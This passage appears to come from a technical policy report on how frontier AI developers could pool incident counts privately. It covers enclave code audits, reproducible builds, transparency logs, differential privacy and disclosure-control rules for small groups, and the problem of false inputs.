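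Mock data would be even more useful for incident statistics than for the evaluations. Each developer could share invented incident records in the format of its real ones, and a government institute could write a single counting program that handled all six formats. The developers would then run the program on their own records, as Dailymotion ran the researchers' code, and send the results to an enclave, which would add them up. This would apply the same definition of an incident to all the records, though it wouldn't make them complete. Google and Anthropic staff have already used PySyft's approval process, which should make at least those two companies easier to persuade.

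Other parts of the pilots would have to change for the six developers. Google could host the enclave in 2026 because its evaluators accepted this, but the developers would need a neutral host, an operating system that outsiders can rebuild, and a way to verify attestation reports without relying on any of the six.

The evaluations also never had to prevent the published result from revealing a contributor's data. If Google and Anthropic, the obvious pair for a first trial, published a combined total, each could subtract its own count to learn the other's. With a third developer, each would still learn the combined count of the other two, which could reveal a lot if that number were very low.

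The evaluator in a double-blind test also gets evidence that is not available to a program that only adds up developers' figures. AVERI put its own questions to Gemini and read the answers, so it could learn things that Google hadn't told it. If developer C submits the number 12 to an enclave, the enclave can confirm only that C submitted 12. Beers and Toner mention that future versions of OpenMined's system could stop companies from gaming audits by deleting a model's logs or swapping an audited model for an unaudited one. Checks on the logs would matter a great deal for incident counts, but in 2025 they were still a proposal.

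Laws and codes also encourage evaluations more than industry-wide totals. Illinois passed a statute in July 2026 that will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already obliges its signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access. These rules give developers a reason to adopt something like PySyft, and once their lawyers and security teams have approved it for audits, a yearly count would be easier to add. Developers could still decline to take part. Every OpenMined deployment so far has let the data owner reject any question, so Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop for important research that companies would otherwise refuse.

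A cheap next experiment would be for three developers to add up invented counts in an enclave that none of them hosts. This would show how long competitors take to approve the same program, which a 28-minute call between a company and a government institute can't show.

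## The cost of auditing the code inside an enclave

Even with a neutral host and a sound way to verify attestation, somebody has to read the code. An attestation report identifies the software in an enclave by its hash, which doesn't show whether the software leaks data.

The counting program can also leak data by accident. Suppose it rejects any number above 200 and prints an error message that includes the number. If developer F typed 2020 instead of 20, the message might go to a log that the host can read, and the host could guess the real count. Or suppose each developer sends its count as text. Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length, so the host would see that C and F had sent two digits and the others one. Every attestation check would pass in both cases, because the enclave would be running exactly the program everyone had agreed on.

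Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, noted similar weaknesses in a system that Google built to run AI models on phone users' private data. A crash tool gave Google's developers access to a program's error output, and the system did not hide the length of messages. Google replied that its software automatically removes user data from such logs. The length problem would be worse with full incident reports, because C's 12 reports would make a visibly larger upload than A's three. Padding every upload to the same size would fix this, but a reviewer would have to think of it.

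### What there is to read

The audit also has to cover the software layers beneath the counting program. Two security firms have reviewed a comparable stack at Meta, which uses enclaves to summarise WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. The last column shows which layers they covered.

| Layer | Purpose | Task that requires it | Covered in the WhatsApp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip microcode and firmware | Encrypts memory and signs attestation reports | Adding and classifying | No |
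| Bootloader | Starts the operating system | Adding and classifying | Yes |
| Guest operating system | Runs the virtual machine | Adding and classifying | Yes |
| Container and its settings | Packages the application with its libraries | Adding and classifying | In part |
| Application | Receives the data and releases the result | Adding and classifying | Yes |
| Model-serving software | Runs the language model | Classifying only | In part |
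| GPU firmware and drivers | Operates the GPU | Classifying only | No |

An auditor also has to check what the software reads when it starts. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta's enclave loaded a configuration file after the chip had taken its measurements. An insider could have added a setting to that file to make the system run their own code. The enclave also accepted unmeasured tables from the host describing the computer's hardware. A malicious host could have used them to add a fake device with access to the enclave's memory. The attestation would have remained valid in both cases. Meta fixed both flaws before launch, but reading the measured software alone would not have been enough to find them.

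### Source code that matches the fingerprint

Auditors read source code, but an enclave runs the compiled program, and the attestation report contains a hash of that program. If the build is reproducible, meaning that it always produces exactly the same file from the same source, anyone can compile the published code and check that the hash matches. Otherwise a developer knows that the enclave is running some fixed program but can't tell whether it was compiled from the source the auditor read.

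*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) shows how an insider could exploit the gap. The bootloader is supposed to check the full 32-byte hash of each piece of software it starts. A Meta engineer could replace it with a version that checks only the first four bytes. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for the engineer to keep altering a malicious file until the first four bytes of its hash match. Normal tests would still pass, and Meta would publish the new bootloader's hash along with a legitimate update. Meta compiled this bootloader by hand at the time of the review, so nobody would have had a record of the change.

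Meta has since automated its builds and started checking where each component came from. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce the whole system when the review ended, and Hess and colleagues marked the problem as only partly resolved.

Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that the six developers could delegate rebuilding the software to an auditor or to one another, because every honest rebuilder gets the same hash. If even one rebuilder got a different hash and published it, the others would know that something was wrong.

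Rebuilding the enclave's code doesn't help auditors check the chip makers' closed microcode and firmware. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) add in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that NVIDIA doesn't publish the details of how its GPU attestation works. A developer can refuse outdated firmware, but that check is easy to get wrong. The WhatsApp app originally trusted the version number in the attestation report, which compromised firmware could have falsified. It now checks the version in a signed AMD certificate that the firmware can't forge.

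### What the published reviews took

Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute between spring and autumn 2025. They spent 21 person-days on the overall architecture, 20 on the encryption and attestation between servers, and 44 on selected components, including the public-facing server, the relay that hides users' internet addresses and the log of approved software. They spent the other 15 writing and reviewing the public report.

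The table compares it with the two reviews of WhatsApp's message summaries.

| Review | Effort | Findings | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, Private AI Compute | 100 person-days | 11 (3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational) | Phone apps, the AMD-based enclave platform, the code of Google's internal encryption protocol |
| Hess and colleagues, WhatsApp | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 days checking fixes | 28 (8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational) | AMD and NVIDIA firmware, physical attacks, much of the model-serving software |
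| Bakos Lang and colleagues, WhatsApp | 115 person-days | 21, of which Meta fixed 16 | Third-party services, open-source and private dependencies |

Even in 100 days, Anderson and colleagues couldn't read everything closely. They gave only a light check to more than 370 internal services that Google's system could contact. They also couldn't run the crash tests themselves, so Google demonstrated them over a shared screen.

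They concluded that Google had protected users well against rogue employees, but not against a decision by Google as a whole to expose their data. One reason is that Google's own central system verifies the attestation reports and tells the other servers whom to trust. Phone users may accept that, but the other five developers probably wouldn't accept it if developer F ran such a system to compute the industry total.

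The two WhatsApp reviews together took about 180 person-days, counting an engineer-week as five days, and they reached different results on the same system. Both found that an insider could keep using an old, vulnerable version of the enclave software, but NCC Group rated this a medium risk and Trail of Bits rated it informational. NCC Group also found that the host could attach unnecessary network connections to the enclave and use them to extract data. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists all 28 of its findings, and this problem isn't among them. The code was changing during the reviews, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a clean report from one auditor would be weaker evidence of security than it appears.

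### Adding six numbers or classifying 41 reports

For a program that only adds counts, reviews of small pieces of security software are a better guide to the cost of an audit. Three consultants spent a total of 20 person-days reviewing a WhatsApp library for publishing users' encryption keys (Bakos Lang, 2023, *Public Report*). An earlier review of a password library took two consultants 15 days (Fernick, 2021, *Public Report*). The counting program would be much shorter than either library.

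Google's Aggregation Service is closer in purpose. It runs in an enclave, combines encrypted reports on how people respond to advertisements, adds noise and returns a summary. Google published its source code in October 2022 and hired NCC Group to review it. According to Google's *Validating the security of the Aggregation Service*, the consultants found no flaws in the design but did find problems in the implementation or its setup, and NCC Group confirmed in spring 2023 that Google had fixed them all.

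The developers could avoid some of the work by choosing an operating system that others have already examined. NCC Group's *Public Report* on Confidential Space, the Google platform behind the 2026 Gemini evaluations, describes a review from spring 2025. The consultants mainly tested the running system rather than reading its code. The version they tested could also use Intel's independent service to verify attestation. Using that service in the Gemini evaluations would have kept Google out of that step.

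Using a language model to classify the incident reports adds the remaining rows of the table to the audit. The serving software is large and changes often, and neither WhatsApp review covered it thoroughly. The model file can also be a risk. Meta stored its models in pickle, a Python format that can run hidden code when a program opens the file. The developers should choose a format that holds only numbers.

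They could reduce the amount of critical code by isolating the model. The serving software would have no network access, and a short separate program would accept only a category for each report from it. A flaw in the serving software might then produce a wrong count, but leaking the text of a report would be very difficult. Bakos Lang and colleagues reason similarly about malicious instructions hidden in WhatsApp messages. They expect such instructions to cause a bad summary at worst, because Meta's model has no access to sensitive functions.

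None of these reviews gives a price. If a consultant charged $2,500 a day, which is only an assumption, 20 days would cost $50,000, or about $8,300 for each of the six developers. A classification system might need about 100 days, as Google's did, which would cost $250,000, or nearly $42,000 each. It wouldn't need a relay to hide users' addresses, because the developers all know each other, but it would need a review of the serving software, which Meta's auditors mostly skipped. These sums are small for companies of this size, which may have more trouble finding people with the right skills.

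### When the software changes

Any change to a measured layer changes the hash, so the previous audit no longer covers what the enclave is running. The developers can't simply stay on the old version, because researchers keep finding flaws in enclaves and manufacturers keep releasing patches. Hess and colleagues advise Meta to install fixes to AMD's firmware as soon as AMD discloses a vulnerability.

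An auditor doesn't have to repeat the whole review each time the code changes. Trail of Bits checked Meta's fixes in five engineer-days, about a twelfth of the time the original review took, and Hess and colleagues expect that later reviews could be narrower. With reproducible builds, the auditor can read the lines that changed, rebuild the program and confirm that nothing else is different.

An audit is much easier to keep up to date for a yearly statistic than for a service like WhatsApp, which runs all the time. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the version Meta launched might differ from the one they reviewed. The developers could freeze the software, have it audited, run it for a day and shut it down. If a serious vulnerability were found in the week before the run, they could postpone it while the auditor checked the patch. Each developer should also accept only that year's hash,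 or the host could run an old version with known weaknesses.

### One auditor for six competitors

Meta paid for both WhatsApp reviews and Google paid for its own. An auditor hired by the company it reviews has a duty to that company but not to the public. Bakos Lang and colleagues make this point about Cloudflare and Fastly, which run parts of the system as a check on Meta. Both have contracts with Meta, so WhatsApp's users ultimately depend on the two companies' fear of damaging their reputations.

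The six developers would be in a better position because each would be both a client of the auditor and a possible victim of a leak, so all six would want the auditor to find any way for one developer to read another's reports. They could split the fee, read the findings together and have their own security teams check the work. Because the WhatsApp reviews differed so much, a second auditor would be worth paying for on the classification system. For the counting program, having the six security teams read the same short file would probably be enough.

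The developers' interests are a less reliable check on how the model categorizes incidents. All six might be happy with a model that classified borderline incidents as harmless, and security auditors wouldn't necessarily object. Someone outside the industry, such as a government institute, should therefore review the model's instructions and test it on invented reports. Having companies pay for their auditors but not select them would suit this part of the work.

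### Public logs of approved software

A software transparency log is a public list of hashes of the programs an operator has approved. A user's device refuses to connect to an enclave whose hash isn't on the list. The log doesn't prevent the operator from approving a malicious program, but doing so leaves a permanent record. Hess and colleagues call this standard "eventual transparency" because it allows malicious code to run for a time, provided someone is likely to discover it.

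This works only if outsiders can examine what was hashed. Meta's log covers the virtual machine, the container, the language model and the instructions to the model. Anyone who accepts the terms can access the first two, but only reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can access the others. Google publishes hashes too, but Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could verify the software. Google's instructions to auditors also didn't explain how to check whether the keys behind an approval were genuine.

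The check against the log can also fail. WhatsApp's app originally accepted entries from test logs that nobody was monitoring. In another case, the enclave's main program started even if the check had failed. Meta fixed both problems. The two sets of reviewers also disagreed about the log's structure. Hess and colleagues describe it as an append-only ledger. Bakos Lang and colleagues found only signed files on Cloudflare's server and saw no sign of the usual single hash covering all the entries, which prevents anyone from quietly removing one.

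Six developers hardly need a log to protect themselves, because they can write the approved hash into their agreement. A log would be more useful to regulators and journalists, who could use it to check years later that the program behind a published total was the one the auditor had approved. It could also list the approved machines. Meta started publishing the identities of its authorised servers after Trail of Bits found that the attestation didn't show whether an enclave was running on Meta's own hardware. If the classification system included anything confidential, the developers could, as Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest, deposit a copy with a third party, who could produce it in a dispute.

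### Whether people are the bottleneck

Trask, Messing and colleagues claim that legal agreements and code review, not the extra computing, now hold back this kind of work. The claim is right for an industry total. A slow enclave could classify all 41 reports for less than $5, while reviewing the program might cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Review would still cost far more than computing if the assumed daily rate were ten times too high.

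The general claim has less support because it rests on two pilots by people who build or use the software, and they haven't published how many hours the lawyers and reviewers spent. The 2026 pilot also ran into a third kind of cost, the engineering work that would have let AVERI inspect all of Gemini's code. Meta's unfinished work on reproducible builds is similar. Auditors can't speed this work up, because the company has to make its software readable before they can start.

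Large models also face hardware limits. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that data could travel unencrypted between GPUs if Meta's model needed more than one, which code review would not prevent.

Most of these costs would disappear if each developer classified its reports in its own enclave and shared only the counts, because a flaw in the serving software could then expose a developer's reports only to that developer.

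## Differential privacy when only a handful of firms report

Even if each developer classifies its reports privately and shares only its counts, everyone still sees the total. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) notes that MPC can't hide anything the total reveals. A total reveals almost nothing about any one contributor when there are thousands, but it can reveal a lot when there are six.

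### What an exact total gives away

A single developer can subtract its own count from the total of 41 to put an upper limit on every other developer's count. C, which had 12 incidents, learns that no other developer had more than 29. Five developers who pool their counts can work out the sixth's exactly.

A well-informed outsider could do the same without any conspiracy. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a financial adviser who works for all but one of the companies whose figures make up a total. An insurer or law firm with five of the six developers as clients would be in the same position. If D withdrew and the others published a corrected total, any reader could work out D's count from the difference between the two totals.

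An aggregate result can reveal every participant's answer. In the 2020 SCRAM computation, every company claimed to block unauthorised ports, MIT News reported. Anyone who knew which companies had taken part therefore also knew how each had answered.

### The rules that statistics offices use

Government statisticians have had this problem for decades, because a table of business turnover by region and industry often has cells that cover only one or two companies. They usually apply one of three rules to decide whether a figure is safe to publish. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, by Linehan and Dineen, lists the same three for Ireland's statistics office.

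| Rule | Publish the total only if | Result for the six counts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | It has at least a set number of contributors, usually three | Six contributors, so it passes |
| Dominance | The largest contributors (often the top two) make up no more than k% of it | C and F make up 78%, so it passes if k is 80 |
| p-percent | What remains after removing the two largest contributions is at least p% of the largest | 45%, so it passes if p is 25 |

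The minimum number of contributors to a published total is usually three, because with two, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. There is no clearly correct minimum. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie, 2022) finds only that higher thresholds reduce both the disclosure risk and the usefulness of the results. With a threshold of ten, a group of six developers could not publish any combined figures.

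The p-percent rule measures how closely one contributor can estimate another's figure. The second-largest contributor is in the best position to do this, and its target is the largest. C subtracts its 12 from 41 and gets 29 as an upper limit for F. The limit is too high by 41 − 20 − 12 = 9, which is 45% of F's 20. In general, if X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when

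X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

A statistics office that checked only the largest contributor's share could miss the danger. Suppose C had 19 incidents and the four smaller developers had 2 between them. F's 20 would be just under half of the total of 41, so the total would pass a rule that let one contributor account for up to 90%. But C could subtract its own 19 and conclude that F had at most 22.

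The handbook chapter recommends the p-percent rule over the top-two dominance rule, which tends to suppress more figures than necessary. A dominance rule with k = 80 corresponds to p = 25. The six counts pass at p = 25 if no firms collude. If C and D pooled their figures, they could work out that F's count is at most 24. That is only 20% above the true count, less than the required 25%, so the total would fail.

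F could also agree to publication no matter what it revealed. Statistics offices accept such waivers and then apply the rule to the largest contributor that hasn't signed one. That would be C, and the same 9 remaining incidents are 75% of C's 12.

According to *Magnitude tabular data*, the rule's p must be kept secret, but all six developers would have read the program that adds up their counts. If C knew that p was 25 and saw that the total had passed, it could work out that F had at most 29 ÷ 1.25, or 23 incidents, which is much closer to the truth than 29. A government institute could enter p as a secret input, but the developers would have to trust its choice.

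### Working backwards from several figures

Publishing a breakdown makes disclosure harder to prevent. Suppose the 41 incidents consist of 24 of one type, 16 of another and 1 of a third, and the developers withhold the 1 because it points to a single company. Any reader can recover it by calculating 41 − 24 − 16, so the developers would have to withhold one of the other figures as well.

Even then, a reader can often narrow down the missing numbers. For example, a table might show ten incidents, of which seven were jailbreaks (prompts that got a model to break its rules) and three were escapes from a test environment. Six of the ten happened before the model's release and four afterwards. The table omits the number of jailbreaks before release, but it must be between three and six, because only six incidents happened before release and at most three of those were escapes.

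Linear programming does this systematically by treating every published figure as an equation and finding the smallest and largest values that each hidden number could have. The SCRAM computation for 25 firms released 161 figures. Magrefty built a linear program from SCRAM's outputs in the 2024 thesis and concluded that they didn't protect the participants adequately, because they revealed sensitive information about individual companies. The same kind of reasoning shows that the largest loss among the 25 firms was between $265,000 and $500,000.

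Rounding the figures slightly doesn't solve the problem if enough figures are released. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that someone who can ask for the total of any subset of contributors can reconstruct nearly all the data unless the error in each answer is large. To stop an attacker with realistic computing power, the error must be at least on the order of the square root of the number of contributors. Their result led to the work that defined differential privacy.

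### The definition of differential privacy

The definition comes from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a paper that first appeared in 2006. They compare two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra contributor. A randomised method M, such as adding up the data and then adding noise, is ε-differentially private if for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

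Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If the chance of publishing a figure above 50 is 10% without F, it can be at most about 27% with F when epsilon is 1, since e is about 2.7. A smaller epsilon forces the two probabilities closer together. At zero they would be identical, and the result would carry no information about any firm. Some methods satisfy a looser version that adds a very small term, δ, to the right-hand side.

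The guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows, so it protects against the subtraction attacks. Suppose five developers collude and think it equally likely that F had 0 incidents or 20. With an ε of 1, the published figure could make them at most 73% sure of either. The Survey Statistician (2026) gives an equivalent limit, which is that a statistical test's chance of detecting the difference can't exceed e^ε times its false-alarm rate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect F's 20 incidents less than 14% of the time.

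Differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about the industry. If the statistics showed that incidents were common among frontier developers, the public would probably assume that firm F had had some, even if F hadn't taken part. Dwork and colleagues make the same point with the example of a smoker whose risk of lung disease becomes clear from a study of other people.

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, S, which is the most that one contributor can change the result. Dwork and colleagues draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away at the same rate on both sides. The probability of noise of size y is proportional to

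e^(−ε|y|/S),

and its standard deviation is √2 × S/ε. Doubling the sensitivity or halving epsilon therefore doubles the noise. The number of contributors doesn't appear in the formula, so the same noise that would disappear in a national census can swamp a total from six companies.

### Hiding a whole company's count

The developers would want to hide each company's entire count, which requires a limit on how large a count can be. Suppose they agree in advance to enter no more than 20 incidents each. The sensitivity is then 20, and with an epsilon of 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 28.3 on a total of 41. The published figure would be within 10 of the truth only 39% of the time, and about 6% of the time it would be negative. The developers could publish a zero instead of a negative number, because processing a result after adding the noise can't weaken the privacy guarantee, but a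 zero would be of little use to anyone trying to learn the number of incidents.

A larger epsilon makes the figure usable but weakens the protection. The last column shows how confident someone who started from even odds could become that F had 20 incidents rather than 0.

| Epsilon | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of publishing a figure within 10 of 41 | Greatest certainty about F |
|---|---|---|---|
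| 0.5 | 56.6 | 22% | 62% |
| 1 | 28.3 | 39% | 73% |
| 3 | 9.4 | 78% | 95% |
| 5 | 5.7 | 92% | 99% |

No calculation can determine which row to choose. Dwork and colleagues treat epsilon as a policy question, and NIST considers the lack of standards an obstacle to using differential privacy well. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are meant to help organisations judge vendors' claims. An epsilon of 5 would be hard to defend for six companies that are each trying to keep a secret from well-informed rivals.

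Lowering the cap doesn't help much either. If each developer could enter at most 10 incidents, the noise would halve, but C and F would both enter 10 and the sum before noise would fall to 29. With both errors, the published figure would typically be off by about 18.5, and no other cap does noticeably better. The developers would also have to choose the cap without looking at the counts, or the cap itself could reveal F's count. If they used the enclave program's limit of 200, the noise would have a standard deviation of 283.

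These figures assume that the noise is added once, to the total. The servers in an MPC protocol can generate it jointly, or the program in an enclave can draw it, so that no developer knows its value. If the developers trusted neither, each would have to add its own noise before sending its count. The six errors would accumulate, raising the standard deviation of the total to 69.3. The IETF draft *Binomial DP in MPC* (2024), on generating noise inside a protocol, gives this as a reason for adding it in one place. Having each developer add a sixth of the noise would not solve the problem, because five colluding developers could subtract their own shares and leave too little to hide the last developer's count.

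Publishing more often also reduces accuracy, because the epsilons of successive releases add up. To keep a year of quarterly totals within an epsilon of 1, the developers could use only 0.25 per quarter. With a cap of 20 per company per quarter, the noise on each total would have a standard deviation of 113, while the average quarter has about 10 incidents. A cap of 20 per company for the whole year would bring the standard deviation back to 28.3 per quarter, nearly three times the average number of incidents. The same arithmetic applies to a breakdown by type of incident.

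Privacy loss accumulates even if statistics are published only once a year. After ten years at an epsilon of 1 per year, the total epsilon would be 10, so the releases together could change the odds of an inference about a company by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

The noise would be smaller relative to the total if more companies took part. With the same cap and average of 6.8 incidents per developer, about 42 developers would have to report to bring the noise's standard deviation below 10% of the total. The developers could perhaps reach that number by admitting companies that adapt other firms' models, but the result would no longer describe frontier developers alone.

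### Hiding a single incident

The developers could settle for hiding whether any particular incident was in the total. One incident changes the total by 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and the standard deviation is only 1.4 at the same epsilon. The published figure would nearly always be between 36 and 46.

This would help a developer that feared a lawsuit over a specific event, since nobody could tell from the total whether it had counted the event. It does very little to hide the developer's overall record. The guarantee weakens with every incident it covers, so for F's 20 the effective epsilon is 20, which allows a published total to be up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely with those incidents as without them. The other five could still pool their counts and subtract them from the total to get F's, give or take an incident or two.

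The choice of what to protect therefore matters at least as much as the choice of epsilon. A reader told only that the industry total was "differentially private with an epsilon of 1" couldn't tell whether its noise was 1.4 or 28.3.

### Methods designed for small groups

Two MIT master's theses have looked for something better for SCRAM. The earlier one, *Beyond Cryptography* (Pence, 2022), studied the simplest operation, counting how many participants gave a particular answer. Because SCRAM had few contributors and its users could tolerate little noise, Pence developed an alternative to differential privacy, called deniable privacy, and concluded that it struck the right balance for SCRAM.

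Magrefty returned to the problem two years later, with three of the researchers behind the 25-firm computation as advisers. The thesis sets two standards for SCRAM's outputs, differential privacy and protection against predicate singling out, in which an attacker finds a description that fits exactly one contributor. Magrefty found the existing privacy methods inadequate for small datasets. The 25 firms' losses help show why. If the researchers had capped each firm's loss at $500,000, an epsilon of 1 would have meant adding noise with a standard deviation of about $707,000 to a total of $580,000, and that total is only one of the 161 figures they released.

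Magrefty proposes two replacements. Integer-binary randomized response turns each company's number into a set of yes-or-no questions, which the company answers using randomized response, an old survey technique in which respondents give a random answer some of the time. *On the Benefits of Sampling in Privacy Preserving Statistical Analysis* (2013) notes that adding noise to the data in this way also provides differential privacy.

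Suppose each developer is asked whether it had more than ten incidents. With an epsilon of 1, each gives its true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27%, because 73 divided by 27 is about e. A developer that answers yes can say that chance may have produced the answer. The developers don't need an enclave or an MPC protocol, because they could read out these randomized answers in a meeting.

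To estimate the true number of yeses, they subtract 1.61, the average number of false yeses if every true answer were no, and then divide by 0.46, the difference between the two probabilities. With six developers, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.35, though the true number must be between 0 and 6. If all six said yes, the estimate would be 9.5 developers with more than ten incidents. Ignoring the answers and always guessing three would give a typical error of only 2, assuming that every number from 0 to 6 was equally likely.

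Adding noise once to the exact number of yeses would reduce the standard deviation to 1.4, but the developers would need an enclave or MPC again. They could also raise epsilon to 3, which would give randomized response a standard deviation of about 0.6, accurate enough to be useful. But 95% of the answers would be true, so F could hardly claim that its yes was due to chance.

Replacing a whole count with several questions uses more of the privacy budget. If the developers also asked who had more than 15 incidents, and split an epsilon of 1 equally between the two questions, the standard deviation for each would be about 4.8. Magrefty designed the conversion to limit accuracy loss, but it would still be hard to learn much from six companies at this level of protection.

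The other replacement, clustering-based output perturbation, groups similar values and publishes summary statistics for each group. For the six counts, the published result might be that four developers averaged 2.25 incidents and two averaged 16. This keeps the overall shape of the data and tells readers that most of the incidents happened at two companies, which the total of 41 does not show. But C would know that it was one of the two, so it could double 16, subtract its own 12 and get F's 20. With this few contributors, each group would need at least three members, and even then two of them could collude against the third.

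Magrefty presents the two techniques as evidence that private computation on small datasets is feasible. That may well be true for 25 firms, or for participants who worry more about outsiders than about each other. Privacy would be much harder to protect among six competitors who know each other's identities.

### Bands and threshold answers

A simpler approach is to publish a less precise total. The program could announce only that the total was between 26 and 50, or above 25. The US Census Bureau similarly has rules for rounding counts before it releases them.

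If the other five developers colluded, their own counts would add up to 21, so a band of 26 to 50 would tell them only that F had between 5 and 29 incidents. The public would still get an accurate band without added noise. A program that added whole-company noise to the total and then reported whether the result was above 25 would be wrong about 22% of the time.

Bands offer no guarantee in the worst case, though. If the other five had 25 incidents between them and the published band was 0 to 25, they would know that F had none. Anyone who could repeatedly ask whether the total was above any given number could also find an exact total between 0 and 120 with seven questions. The developers would therefore have to fix the bands before they saw any data and keep them for years, even if the total stayed in the same band and the statistic showed no change.

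The program could also publish how many developers had more than ten incidents, which in the example is two. If the other five developers colluded, they would learn whether the sixth had more than ten incidents, but not its exact count. A result of zero or six would reveal every developer's answer, as SCRAM's result for ports did, so the program might report only "fewer than three" or "three or more".

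The table compares these options for the six counts. The noisy ones use an epsilon of 1.

| What the developers publish | Error | What the other five could learn about F by colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | None | Exactly 20 |
| Total in a band of 26 to 50 | Exact figure unknown | Between 5 and 29 |
| Number of developers with more than ten incidents | None | More than ten |
| Total with noise to hide one incident | Standard deviation 1.4 | About 20 |
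| Total with noise to hide one company | Standard deviation 28.3 | Very little |
| Total of counts that each developer has made noisy | Standard deviation 69.3 | Very little |
| Randomized yes-or-no answers | Standard deviation 2.35 on a number from 0 to 6 | Very little |

For six developers, a yearly band or the exact yearly total seems more sensible than a total with whole-company noise, which could be anything from 0 to 100. An exact total makes sense only if each developer accepts that the other five could collude to learn its count. Some might, since a count without details isn't worth much and rivals who pooled their counts would be taking a legal and reputational risk. The developers could also start with bands and move to exact totals later, but switching back to bands wouldn't help for years whose exact totals were already published.

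### Many users inside one developer

Differential privacy works much better inside a single AI company, where the contributors are millions of users. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a differentially private system that summarises what people use a chatbot for. Clio, an earlier system for Anthropic's Claude, tells a language model to leave out personal details and releases summaries only of large groups of conversations. Its protection depends on how well the model follows those instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which is about extracting private information from such summaries, contrasts Clio's protection with Urania's formal guarantee.

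Urania first groups similar conversations with a differentially private clustering method. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is below a threshold. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample. The system adds noise to the number of times each keyword appears and keeps the most frequent ones. Finally, a language model writes a summary of the group from those keywords alone, so the summary can't reveal anything more about the conversations than the noisy keywords do.

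The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for clustering, group sizes and keywords. If the total is 1, split equally among the three, the noise on each group size has a standard deviation of about 4.2, because one conversation changes the size of a group by 1. That would be a large error for an industry with 41 incidents, but it is less than 3% of 150 conversations, the average group size in the simplified version of Clio that Liu and colleagues used for comparison.

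Google has since used Urania on real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana tool to create or edit images. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), evaluators in earlier tests preferred some of Urania's summaries to ones made without privacy protection, and an attack that tried to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data had little success. Both findings come from Urania's designers. *SHIP* (2026) compares a later system with five differentially private methods, including Urania.

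A developer could use the same approach to publish how often people try to get help with a cyberattack or a weapon. This would produce useful risk statistics with little noise and protect the users, but it would reveal the developer's own rate of attempted misuse to within a few conversations. Even if six developers pooled such counts, any five of them could together subtract their own from the total and find the sixth's almost exactly.

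Pooling would also weaken the protection for users. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, points out that differential privacy relies on identifying the same individual consistently across datasets, which isn't possible when several organisations each bring their own data. Someone who used three developers' chatbots would appear in the pooled data as three people. Noise set to protect one record with an epsilon of 1 would protect that person only with an epsilon of 3, and the developers couldn't correct for this without comparing their lists of users.

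## False, missing and incomparable reports

Encryption, noise and bands don't check whether developers' numbers are correct, so if developer F left out 15 of its 20 incidents, the published total would be 26 instead of 41. F agreed to take part because its count would stay secret, and that secrecy would also keep everyone else from noticing the omission.

*Lightweight and Secure Two-Party Range Queries over Outsourced Encrypted Databases* (2014) states that no secure protocol can prevent a participant from changing its input. Cryptographers call a protocol secure if it does as well as an imaginary helper who collects everyone's numbers, works out the result and reveals nothing else. A participant could lie to the helper too, so a protocol can meet this definition without preventing false inputs. Unlike the helper, a real trusted third party can ask F why its figure is so low.

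The total can also be wrong without anyone lying. F might type 2 instead of 20, define an incident more narrowly than C does, or never have searched its records. F might also not take part, which would leave a total of 21. SCRAM's researchers couldn't clean the data because they never saw it, and for the same reason nobody could clean these counts.

### Proofs about the form of a number

Cryptographers can force a participant to follow the protocol once it has chosen its input. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a general way to turn a protocol that assumes good behaviour into one that withstands cheating. As *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains, each participant attaches a zero-knowledge proof to its messages, showing that it computed them correctly from its private input. If F entered a false figure of 5, it could still prove that it had processed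 the 5 correctly.

Range checks like the one in *Prio* limit which values a contributor can submit, and *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) requires similar proofs when contributors' numbers must come from a restricted set. But a false number still passes if it is an allowed value, so a contributor could report 5 when the true number is 20.

Other checks have the same limit. *Senate* (2020), a system for joint data analysis, tests whether each party's list is in strictly increasing order. A list of incident numbers that passed this test would have no duplicates but could still omit any number of incidents. In *Secure Computation Framework for Multiple Data Providers Against Malicious Adversaries* (2020), the computing parties stop with the message "Bad Input" if a provider has encoded its data inconsistently, but they accept a false number that is encoded correctly.

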